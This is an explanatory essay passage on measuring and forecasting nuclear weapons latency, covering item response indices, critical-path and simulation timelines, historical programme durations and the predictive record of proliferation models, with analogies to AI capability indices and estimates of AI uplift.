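The entries for the United States show why it helps to allow for error. For 1943, during the Manhattan Project, the data record the country as enriching uranium, reprocessing and pursuing a weapon, but lacking nuclear engineering. That last entry probably relies on the old proxy of three years' experience with a research reactor, which no country could have had by then. Taking the weakest indicator as the score would give the wartime United States a zero. In an item response model, one wrong entry lowers the score, but the other fifteen can outweigh it.

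Smith and Spaniel estimated the model with Bayesian methods, which start from a broad guess about each unknown quantity and use the data to narrow it to a range of plausible values. Each country therefore gets a range as well as a score for each year. When two countries' ranges mostly overlap, neither clearly ranks above the other, even if their scores differ.

According to Alyssa Martinec's slides on the paper, weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants are relatively noisy indicators. The first and last are easy to explain, since a government can look into building a bomb without being able to build one, and it can buy a power plant from abroad. Reprocessing is more surprising because it yields fissile material. It may be noisy because a laboratory that separates a few grams can get the same "yes" as an industrial plant. Whatever the reason, low discrimination doesn't mean that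 an indicator is unimportant. North Korea got its first weapons material through reprocessing, so a statistical model that gives the step little weight would understate how much closer it brought the country to a bomb.

Smith and Spaniel also revisited published results with their new scores to show how other researchers could account for measurement error. With Bayesian estimates, researchers usually do this by running an analysis many times, each time drawing a different plausible score for every country. If the result stays similar across the draws, it probably doesn't depend on small errors in the scores. In a simple regression, random error in an explanatory variable pulls its estimated effect towards zero, so a researcher who ignores the error may wrongly conclude that capability has little effect.

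Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, show that changing the index can reverse the sign of an estimated effect as well as shrink it, and that the sign can also change for other variables in the same regression. They also prove that no weighted-sum index can guarantee reliable estimates of every effect in such a regression. Their examples concern American elections and political attitudes, but the proof applies to any hidden quantity that researchers replace with such an index.

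### What ν-CLEAR cannot be used for

The most serious limit is that using the full score to predict possession or pursuit of nuclear weapons is circular, because both are among the 16 indicators. A country that starts a weapons programme gets an extra "yes", which raises its score, and the researcher then finds that high scores go with weapons programmes. Using last year's score does not fix this, because programmes last for years and last year's score already includes the same "yes".

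The same indicators are reasonable for describing what a country can do, since a country that has tested a bomb can make one. A researcher who wants to predict weapons programmes could drop the test, exploration, pursuit and possession items and refit the model on the remaining twelve. Smith and Spaniel report that their scores are consistent with known patterns of nuclear proficiency, but this is a fairly easy check to pass because the data include which countries had the bomb.

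The model also assumes that one underlying trait explains all the answers. Pursuit depends on what a government wants as well as what it can do, so a high score may partly reflect desire. Japan and the Netherlands can enrich uranium but would answer "no" on pursuit, and the model would count that "no" as evidence that they are less able.

Millimet and Paloyo distinguish between two kinds of indicators. Some reflect a hidden trait, as answers to a financial quiz reflect financial literacy. Others are components of the thing being measured, as a house and a car are components of a household's wealth. Indicators that reflect a trait are interchangeable, so losing one does little harm, but leaving out a component has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. An item response model assumes that indicators reflect a trait. That makes sense for a nuclear test, which results from proficiency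 with nuclear technology. Steel and nitric acid production don't result from that proficiency. They are components, as is fissile material.

Martinec also notes that the model has no built-in dynamics, so it treats France in 1975 and France in 1976 as unrelated cases. A change in one entry can then make a country's score jump, although real expertise builds up and fades over years. Because a country's successive years are related, the 8,086 country-years also contain much less independent evidence than 8,086 unrelated cases would.

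The model also leaves out direct links between activities. A country that pursues weapons often builds an enrichment plant for that purpose, and the indicators for chemical engineers and nitric acid draw on closely related industries. Such pairs agree more often than a shared ability would explain. This extra agreement may cause the model to overestimate how informative both items are, and so count the same fact more than twice.

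### The same mathematics for AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses almost the same formula to score AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The test-takers are models instead of countries, and the items are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), funded by Google DeepMind, sets out the method. Its purpose is to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks, since models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks and developers move on to new ones. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Overlaps between benchmarks make the comparison possible. If one model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores help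 to place both benchmarks, and every other model tested on either, on the same scale.

The formula predicts a model's average score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which is another name for discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is Bayesian and gives each model a 90 percent range. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so going from an expected score of 20 percent to one of 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

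The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 percent more capability than 130. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts GPT-5 nano at about 139 and GPT-5 mini at about 142. GPT-5 nano solved 8 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini solved 19 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that the index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside quantity, which also makes it harder to interpret.

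The scores agree with other measures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the ECI and a capability measure built from different benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) found a similar ordering with a simpler model that gives every task the same discrimination. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, ranks AI agents with an adapted version of Epoch AI's method. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra second, but ranking the agents by plain pass rate gave almost the same order.

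That last result is consistent with nuclear latency research, where dropping three of Meyer's ten indicators barely changed the ranking. When the same measures are available for every case, elaborate weighting often makes little difference. The bigger gain for AI comes from handling missing results, which are less of a problem when researchers can fill in the same indicators for every country.

One number still misses some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second dimension in the scores. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills. It argues that a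 single scale stops working when it also includes people, because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

### What a general score leaves out about harm

The ECI was not designed to measure danger and would be a poor measure of it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, which a model carries out in several steps on its own. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists separate versions of the index for only two fields, software engineering and mathematics. Software skill is closely related to hacking skill, so the index is probably somewhat useful for judging whether a model could help with cyberattacks. It is much less useful for judging whether a model could help a novice with practical laboratory work.

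The score also describes a model, while accessibility depends on the person or group using it. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in practice if one refuses dangerous requests and the other has freely available weights and no working safeguards. Epoch AI takes each model's best result on each benchmark across the settings tested, which is a sensible way to find the upper limit of what a model can do, but an ordinary user may get much less out of the model. The score also leaves out speed and price, as Ho and colleagues point out, and both would matter to a fraudster sending a million messages.

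The score also doesn't show which step of a harmful project a model makes easier. A model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics and coding, yet its uplift for an attack might be close to zero if it remained useless at the one step that stops most attackers. Improving at only that step might barely raise a model's score.

An analyst could fit a new item response model to tests that bear directly on a harm, but the difficulty of causing the worst harms would be hard to estimate, because the method needs both successes and failures to locate an item's difficulty. Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them. For a catastrophe that nobody has caused with AI, the data contain no successes. The analyst could conclude that the task was too hard for everyone who tried it, but any estimate of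 how much too hard would come mostly from the analyst's starting assumptions.

The model makes more sense for individual steps, where some people succeed and others fail. Several tests of the same skill can reasonably substitute for one another, so a weighted sum of their results causes little distortion. The analyst can then convert the results into a chance of success at each step and multiply these chances together, so that high scores on other steps don't hide the lack of an essential capability.

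## Estimating the time to a first weapon

Sagan defines latency as a length of time, but none of the scores described so far is measured in months or years. Researchers have estimated the time in two main ways. Some list the work a state still has to do and estimate how long each part should take. Others look up how long earlier programmes took. For a state that starts without fissile material, estimates range from four years to well over a decade, and much of the gap has little to do with engineering.

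### Estimates from engineering and from history

In 1977, a team led by the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter sorted states without nuclear weapons by what they already had. Sagan summarises the estimates from the team's book, *Swords from Plowshares*.

| Starting point in 1977 | States | Work remaining | Time to first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to fissile material | 9, including Japan, West Germany and South Africa | Turn the material into metal; design, build and test a weapon | 1 year |
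| A reactor, but no fissile material outside its fuel | 15, including Israel, Pakistan and Iran | The same, plus a reprocessing plant | 4 years |
| No nuclear infrastructure | All others | A reactor and a reprocessing plant | 6 years or more |

The one-year figure assumes that a state does all the remaining work at the same time. The four-year figure is the time needed to build a reprocessing plant, assuming the state finishes everything else in the meantime. That assumption can't be quite right, because nobody can make plutonium metal before the plant has separated some plutonium. Sagan notes that the team never explained this. The classes also depend on what outsiders knew. Israel appears among the states four years from a bomb, although historians generally think it had built its first weapons about ten years earlier.

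Wohlstetter's team called its figures rough approximations based on American experience. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is far more detailed. It divides the project into 196 tasks, from refining uranium ore to final assembly, and estimates the time, labour, energy and money each would require at a normal pace and at a faster, more expensive one.

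At the normal pace, a state would need 338 weeks, or six and a half years, to produce a first batch of six weapons. A crash programme would take 260 weeks, so the extra resources would save only 23 percent of the time. A state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, about four years, to produce its first weapon.

These estimates also rely on American experience. Sagan thinks they could be too short for a state that is worse organised than the United States was, or too long for one that skips the careful testing American designers came to expect. That testing included 24 weeks for a mock-up to check that the weapon fits its delivery vehicle. A state could also finish much of the weapon design in secret before it has any material.

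A 2005 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, instead used the history of many countries' programmes. The tally of interested and successful states given near the start comes from this report, which also gives times. The table below shows some of its figures, as reproduced by Sagan.

| Technology | States interested | States that succeeded | Average years to a pilot plant | Average years to significant production |
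|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Gaseous diffusion enrichment | 6 | 5 | not given | 6 |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Laser enrichment | 14 | none recorded | not given | not given |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Electromagnetic enrichment has the shortest average time to production in the table, but its three-year figure comes from a single programme, because only one of the eleven interested states succeeded with it. The 14-year average for centrifuges has a similar problem, since it leaves out states that gave up. A forecast therefore needs both the chance that a programme succeeds and the time it takes if it does.

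The laboratory concluded that its times were representative of current efforts. Sagan disagrees, because the averages mix advanced industrial states with much poorer ones, and early programmes with later ones that faced stricter export controls. Comparing rows is risky for the same reason. Centrifuges may look slower than gaseous diffusion partly because different states tried each method, and at different times.

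### The critical path

A state can do many of the 196 tasks at once, so the project takes as long as its longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Project managers call this chain the critical path. Adding up the durations of all 196 tasks would greatly overestimate the time.

Suppose a weapons project has only four tasks, with invented durations:

- building an enrichment plant takes 30 months
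- producing enough fissile material takes 12 months, once the plant is ready
- designing the weapon takes 18 months and can start immediately
- making the weapon takes 4 months, once the state has both the material and the design.

The critical path consists of building the plant, producing the material and manufacturing the weapon, and takes 46 months. The design is ready at month 18 but isn't needed until month 42, so it has 24 months of slack. If better software cut the design work from 18 months to 6, the state would not get its weapon any sooner, whereas building the plant six months faster would bring the weapon forward by six months.

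For a state that already has the material, however, the critical path is design followed by manufacture, which takes 22 months, and the same software would cut that to 10. The value of faster design therefore depends on what the state already has.

Shortening the critical path also has limits. If the first state could buy a finished plant, it would avoid 30 months of construction but get its weapon only 24 months earlier, because the design would then be the slowest part. Some tasks have a minimum duration that more money cannot reduce. Both effects probably help explain why the crash programme in Harney and colleagues' estimate saved so little time.

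Several of the same researchers later studied how an outside government could best delay a weapons project. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) shows that the best target may be off the critical path. In its small example, interfering with any critical task delays the project by two weeks. Interfering with one other task, which has two weeks of slack, delays that task by six weeks and the whole project by four. Military planners to whom the researchers presented the problem had typically assumed that the best targets would all be critical tasks.

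### Simulating a whole programme

A critical path calculated from average task durations usually underestimates the total time. Suppose two independent tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but the state has to wait for the slower one. Both finish in one year only a quarter of the time, so the average wait is two and a half years. With dozens of parallel tasks, the chance that at least one runs late is much higher.

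The latency tool that David Sweeney and William Charlton developed at Texas A&M University estimates the time to a first weapon by simulation. It represents a weapons programme as a stochastic Petri net, a network that links activities to the conditions they depend on. An activity can begin only when all its conditions hold. It then takes a randomly drawn amount of time, and finishing it makes further activities possible. Repeated runs give a range of times rather than a single estimate.

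Charlton lists three assumptions in *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*: the state has decided to build a weapon, the analyst knows the network of possible routes, and the analyst can estimate how long each activity takes. Charlton calls them simple, but most of the difficulty is in the last two.

The tool is also meant to account for the state's motivation. *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency* (Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues, 2009), an early paper, made latency depend on the priority a government gives the programme as well as on its technology and resources. The Texas A&M centre behind the project, the Center for Nuclear Security Science and Policy Initiatives (NSSPI), describes the result as an "effective time" that includes the state's motivation and its willingness to spend. An optional part of the tool selects the state's route by scoring the alternatives on several attributes.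 Sweeney's dissertation, *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), found that this might make the most likely estimate more accurate in some cases but required many more assumptions.

Combining motivation and capability in a single number makes the estimate harder to interpret. A capable state that barely wants a weapon could have the same estimated time as a less capable state that is desperate for one, and the two would call for different responses. It would be clearer to report separate times for a crash programme and a leisurely one, as Harney and colleagues did.

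The Texas A&M researchers applied the tool to several countries:

- For the United States, Sweeney used the Manhattan Project to check that the tool worked and to see which settings lengthened the expected time and which widened the range.
- For Pakistan, the simulation suggested that A. Q. Khan changed the route the programme took but may have had little effect on how long it took.
- South Africa's programme served as a further historical check.
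- For South Korea, the tool compared possible future plants. Either of two kinds of reprocessing would shorten the time to a weapon, and commercial enrichment would shorten it most.
- For India, Nurym (2021), in *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case*, calculated the time to the country's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The result was "reasonably accurate", according to NSSPI (2021).

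These tests are encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers knew how each historical programme had turned out when they drew the network and chose the durations, so they were not predicting anything. All four programmes also ended in a weapon or a test explosion, so the tests leave out programmes that failed. Sweeney acknowledges that historical checks substitute for experimental validation, which is impossible for a simulation of future events.

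The South Korean comparison is probably more reliable than any single date from the tool. If the assumed time to make a weapon from finished material is a year too short, the same error applies whichever plant South Korea builds, so it affects the comparison much less than the date.

### Why real programmes departed from the estimates

If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, programmes should have become faster as knowledge spread. They became slower. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders made a clear commitment to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. (One of the ten was Iran's, whose outcome Hymans left open.)

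The states that succeeded were poorer when they started than those that failed, with an average income per person of $3,773 against $5,520 in 1990 dollars, so money doesn't explain the difference. Hymans attributes it to management. In the successful early projects, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work. Many later projects were in countries where a powerful leader could overrule technical staff or promote people for their loyalty.

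China is a useful test. It was poor, isolated and ruled by an autocrat, yet it exploded its first device nine years after starting, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. Iraq, by contrast, spent roughly a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

Analysts still dispute how close Iraq came to a weapon. Sagan notes that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found its programme much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq might have had a bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that date was too early. North Korea is harder to reconcile with the management explanation. Hymans has described it as the type of state that manages such programmes badly, but it still produced fissile material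 and tested a weapon.

The slowdown also partly reflects which states were trying, since few of the rich, well-organised states that could have moved quickly made a serious attempt after 1970. The 17-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long Japan would take. It is also imprecise, because it is based on only three successes.

More worryingly, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, after studying centrifuge development in 20 countries, that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 had built their enrichment facilities without such help. Citing Kemp, Milan (2025) writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build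 a small plant.

Kemp found that home-grown programmes that used a simple design took an average of two years to develop it. PNNL's figure of 14 years measures the time to significant production of material, while Kemp's measures only the development of a working design. A state with a working design still has to build many machines, run them together and make a weapon.

Kemp and Hymans agree more than their conclusions suggest. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, Kemp said that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. They differ over how many states would find this hard. Kemp named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions, and expected the problem to affect only a small group of future programmes. Hymans thinks it affects most developing countries. Some of the disagreement comes from their choice of cases,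 since Kemp counts as successes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb.

Foreign help is another source of error in timeline estimates, because it can slow a programme as well as speed it up. PNNL found that the time to success depended strongly on outside help or on a country's own industrial maturity. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes how Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge in favour of plans that Khan had stolen in Europe. The plans were incomplete, came without the tacit knowledge of the people who had drawn them, and were for a design that its European developers had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, three times the average for the simple home-grown ones.

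This fits Sweeney's simulation, in which Khan made little difference to Pakistan's timing. Libya did even worse with the help it received. It bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from Khan's network in 1997, and when it gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans thinks well-managed projects can benefit greatly from foreign help, so the time saved by the same purchase could range from nothing to years, depending on how well a state manages its project.

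Export controls lengthen some tasks without making them impossible. In Jenkins's summary of Kemp's view, they force a state to develop equipment at home and spend time fixing the resulting problems. They cannot fully explain the slowdown because, as Hymans notes, international safeguards were feeble until the early 1990s, and projects had already been running slowly for two decades by then.

Finally, governments differ in how much they hurry. Some of the states that built weapons started in wartime, while others kept a slow programme going as insurance. Sagan reports that President Nasser gave Egypt's nuclear programme a low priority and a small budget in the 1960s, partly because its head was an ally of Nasser's main rival. The length of a programme like that is very weak evidence of what its engineers could have done.

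### Can one number measure latency?

Sagan concludes that any general measure of nuclear latency is "likely to be a chimera". Two states with the same technology can take very different lengths of time to build a weapon. They may differ in management, urgency and outside help, or one may want a single crude device while the other wants an arsenal of missile warheads.

This is a good argument against ranking every country by a single estimate in months, but it is weaker against narrower estimates. The best known of these is breakout time, the time a state would need to get enough fissile material for one weapon. For a state with a working plant, breakout time depends mostly on the plant's capacity and the material already on hand. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon, so a short breakout time does not mean that a usable weapon is equally close.

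Even this limited measure is useful to governments. Policymakers like to have at least six months of breakout time to plan a response, according to a University of Virginia article, *Engineering nuclear nonproliferation* (2014). They can act on a rough estimate if they know which way it is likely to be wrong. Overestimating the breakout time harms their planning more than underestimating it.

Analysts can also specify the conditions each estimate assumes, namely where the country starts, what it wants to build, and how hard it is trying. This doesn't make a general measure workable, but it addresses most of Sagan's objection. Giving a range of times for each set of conditions is less convenient than ranking countries, but much less likely to mislead.

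### Timing a project with AI

Harney and colleagues gave each task two durations, and this method applies fairly directly to AI. An analyst of AI-enabled harm could record how long each task takes an actor with existing tools and how long it takes with a particular AI system. The uplift in time is the difference between the critical path lengths calculated from the two sets of durations.

Take an invented project that requires some software, a piece of equipment and hands-on practice.

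| Task | Can start after | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Immediately | 6 | 2 |
| Writing software | Planning | 24 | 4 |
| Waiting for equipment | Planning | 20 | 20 |
| Hands-on practice | Equipment arrives | 12 | 10 |
| Final stage | Software and practice | 4 | 4 |

The durations add up to 66 weeks without AI and 40 with it, or 39 percent less. But a team that can do several tasks at once would take 42 weeks without AI and 36 with it, only 14 percent less. The most impressive improvement, in software, saves this team no time because the software would have been ready before the practice ended even without AI.

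AI saves more time for a person working alone than for a team. Without AI, the software is unfinished when the equipment arrives, and one person can't write code and practise at the same time, so the project takes 46 weeks. With AI it takes 36, the same as for the team. In this example the AI system does the work of the missing colleagues, so the analyst has to record labour as well as time and work out the path separately for each actor tier.

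Researchers would have to time people on each task with and without AI. Evaluators already measure the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, but a model that can finish a week of programming may not shorten a 20-week wait for equipment. For a fraud or a computer intrusion, where nearly all the tasks are digital, the same ability could shorten most of them.

AI could also change the route people take to a weapon. It might suggest one that avoids the slow equipment, and an analyst who had timed only the old route would then underestimate the uplift. Or it might give plausible but wrong advice that leads a novice to a harder route, as the stolen plans did with Pakistan. Timing single tasks would miss both effects, so some trials should let people attempt a whole project and choose their own approach.

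Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. AI might help a state develop centrifuge parts faster, but it might also help other governments find its centrifuge plant, and poor organisation and the need for tacit knowledge would still slow the work. The argument is plausible for nuclear weapons, which require large plants and many people over several years. It is less convincing for harms that a small group can carry out in a few weeks with a computer, because others have much less time to notice and respond.

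A time estimate can also provide the chance of success needed to assess accessibility. If 120 of 1,000 simulated attempts finish within a year, the chance of success within that year is 12 percent. Attempts that never finish stay in the total as failures, which avoids the flaw in PNNL's averages. The simulation must therefore include the chances that people get stuck or give up, based on evidence about the actor tier being assessed.

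## How well the nuclear measures predicted events

Of the 31 states that Fuhrmann and Tkach list as having had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, 10 went on to build nuclear weapons, so predicting a weapon from every such plant would have been wrong for about two-thirds of these states. Researchers have tried to make better predictions with regressions, machine learning and expert judgement, and some have tested their models on cases not used to build them. The results suggest that capability is a good guide to which states cannot build a weapon soon but does not predict well which states will build one.

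### Latency as a yes-or-no forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that every state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant will build nuclear weapons and that no other state will. If we take the number of states as 195, the record to 2012 is as follows.

| | Built weapons | Never built weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Had a plant | 10 | 21 |
| Never had a plant | 0 | 164 |

The rule that states with a plant will build weapons correctly identifies all ten states that did. It also produces 21 false positives, or 11 percent of the 185 states that never built any. Because those 185 states so greatly outnumber the ten, even this low false-positive rate means that only 32 percent of the states with a plant (10 of 31) went on to build a weapon.

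Overall, the rule is right about 174 states, or 89 percent. A forecaster who said that no state would ever build a bomb would be right about 185, or 95 percent, but would miss every state that built one. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge forecasts of rare events.

Placing all ten states that built nuclear weapons in the top row is also weak evidence of predictive power. A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and all ten made their own, so they had to end up there. Any necessary condition passes this test. Every nuclear-armed state also has an electricity grid, but having a grid doesn't predict weapons, because nearly every other state has one too. A necessary condition predicts well only if few states meet it without going on to build a weapon.

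Timing is also a problem. If a government built its plant because it had already decided to make a bomb, as the United States did at Oak Ridge, anyone who spotted the plant would have been detecting that decision rather than predicting it.

Stricter definitions improve the rule's predictions a little. Limiting the rule to states that could make enough material for at least one bomb leaves 20 states in Fuhrmann's later grouping, 10 of which built weapons. Limiting it to states whose plants had a military use leaves 22, of which 45 percent built weapons. Both figures overstate the rule's accuracy, because a state that has made a bomb passes either test by definition. The second test also requires knowing a plant's purpose, which is partly a fact about intent.

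Forecasting the year in which a state will acquire nuclear weapons is even harder. One of the main statistical studies covers 5,784 country-years in which a state could have acquired them, and at most ten states did. A model that always predicted "no" would be right for over 99.8 percent of those country-years.

### What the regressions found

Two studies shaped the statistical literature most. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the route to a bomb into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. Jo and Gartzke (2007) modelled two stages, first which states pursue a weapon and then which of those with a programme end up possessing one. They included their seven-item resource index as one measure of opportunity, alongside measures of willingness such as threats,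 alliances and domestic unrest.

The table follows the comparison in Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011), *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

| | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1945–2000 | 1939–1992 |
| Size | 154 countries, 5,215 to 5,784 country-years depending on the stage | 8,278 country-years |
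| Stages | Explore, pursue, acquire | Pursue, possess |
| Main factors linked to proliferation | Low economic development, external threats, no security guarantee from an ally, weak ties to the world economy | For pursuit: security concerns and technological capability. For possession: security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics |

Both studies found that threats matter. They seem to disagree about the economy, since Singh and Way link proliferation to low development, while Jo and Gartzke link possession to economic capacity. This may be partly because Singh and Way used income per person, which can be low in a large country that still has plenty of engineers and factories. Only Jo and Gartzke included the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

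A factor can have a statistically significant link with proliferation, meaning one that would be unlikely to appear by chance, and still be of little use to a forecaster. If rivalry with a neighbour doubled a state's chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, a researcher with enough data could be confident that the effect was real. But the best forecast for any given state in any given year would still be that it would not start a programme. PNNL researchers who worked with Singh and Way's data also noted that significance does not show which variables matter most.

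### Testing the models on cases they had not seen

Mark Bell (2016) applied three tests to the literature's explanations of proliferation. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his results and agree with most of them. They count 31 variables under scrutiny, a large number for an event that has happened ten times.

His first test, extreme bounds analysis, repeats a regression with many combinations of control variables. If a variable's estimated effect disappears in many of them, the original finding probably depended on which controls the researcher chose. Most of the variables that earlier studies had reported as significant did badly on this test.

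Bell then used cross-validation, a form of out-of-sample test. The researcher sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts the part set aside, then repeats this with a different part. Some variables did fairly well on the data used for fitting, but predictions for new cases were poor overall. The published models predicted little better than an extremely simple model.

The last test, and the most favorable to the models, used random forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits the cases by a series of questions, such as whether a state has a rival and then whether its income exceeds some level. It can detect combinations of conditions that an ordinary regression misses, for instance when threats matter only in states without a powerful ally. Even so, Bell found no variable that consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

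These results are strong evidence against forecasting with the published models, but weaker evidence about causes. As Bell acknowledged, a variable can matter and still predict poorly because its measure is poor or because it works indirectly. The effect of a threat, for example, depends on how leaders perceive it, and two leaders may see the same neighbour differently.

Solingen and Malnight also criticize how statistical studies measure their variables. Solingen's theory is that leaders who stake their political survival on joining the world economy tend to avoid nuclear weapons. Studies usually represent this outward-looking strategy with trade as a share of the economy. But South Korea's President Park Chung-hee adopted such a strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so this measure would have misclassified it. They also argue that most models just add the effects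 of separate factors, and that successive years in one country are not independent observations.

Those criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the alternative forecasts any better. A historian who already knows that South Korea gave up its weapons programme may be more likely to classify its governing coalition as outward-looking. A proper test would need coders to classify coalitions without knowing what happened next, followed by the same out-of-sample checks that Bell applied to the other explanations.

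How a researcher divides the data also affects how hard the test is. If Pakistan in 1985 is in the fitting data and Pakistan in 1986 is in the test data, a model can do well just because the two years look alike. A test that holds back whole countries, or all the later years, is closer to what a forecaster faces.

In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) designed their models to forecast and judged competing theories by their out-of-sample predictions. They also looked for "triggers", the conditions under which a state is most likely to move from latent capacity to a full weapons effort. Triggers are the right target for latency research because most latent states never start such an effort.

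Old triggers may not remain reliable predictors, however. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, fitted models to a moving window of years and tested each on other periods to see where its patterns still held. The forces behind proliferation had shifted over time as nuclear technology became easier to get, the Cold War ended, and a system of treaties and inspections developed. A model trained mainly on the 1950s could therefore mislead a forecaster in the 2010s. Ordinary cross-validation can hide this problem because a random split puts years from every period in both the training and test sets.

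### Capability and motive together

In PNNL's 2011 exercise, Coles and colleagues directly tested how much capability contributes to a forecast. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors feeding into it. Laboratory experts supplied the probabilities. One version used only technical factors (nuclear technology, fissile material and economic capacity), another used only social and political factors, and a third combined the two.

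The team then "back-cast" every country's propensity to proliferate in each past year and compared it with Singh and Way's record of which countries were uninterested, exploring, pursuing or armed. They turned each of those four categories into a set of probabilities across five levels of propensity, then measured its distance from the back-cast probabilities. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and about 1.4 is the worst possible one.

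The combined model's average distance from the truth was 0.73, against 0.83 for the technical model and 0.86 for the social one. It came closer to the truth than the technical model in 59 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were equally good. Adding motive to capability therefore helped only a little. The team warned that the results depended on how they had converted the categories into probabilities.

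The figures look worse against a simple benchmark. A forecaster who called every country "not interested" in every year would score 0 whenever that was true and at most 1.4 otherwise. The average would exceed 0.73 only if more than half of all country-years belonged to states that were exploring, pursuing or holding nuclear weapons, and only a small minority of countries ever did so. The comparison is a little unfair, since a state can have a high propensity and never act on it. Still, it means the exercise is evidence of the three models' relative value, but not that any of them forecasts well.

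The network wrongly gave Libya a low propensity on both technical and social grounds, although Libya pursued a weapon for years. The technical model gave higher scores than the social one for Australia, Belgium, Canada and Germany, as one would expect for rich countries with little reason to want a bomb.

Coles and colleagues also checked whether capability tends to come before pursuit. They correlated pursuit with a seven-part index of nuclear technology, allowing for delays of up to five years. With the longest delay, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.74 for India but fell from 0.77 to 0.62 for Iraq. They found no general pattern across countries.

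Capability predicts badly, perhaps partly because other governments react to it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, even though civil nuclear power gives a state trained engineers, reactors and an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. Among states with weapons programmes, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed.

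Miller argues that an energy programme makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, because it attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. It also gives a state more to lose from sanctions, because its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and parts. Governments put many of these restraints in place because they feared that nuclear energy would spread nuclear weapons, so the forecast of proliferation may have helped to prevent it. With so few weapons programmes to study, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there is none, and other researchers have linked some kinds of nuclear assistance to proliferation. But with any public measure of capability, a warning that governments act on will look like a false positive if nothing happens.

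### How American intelligence learned to forecast

Intelligence agencies were forecasting proliferation decades before political scientists had datasets. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked nearly 200 assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from US National Intelligence Estimates produced between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct.

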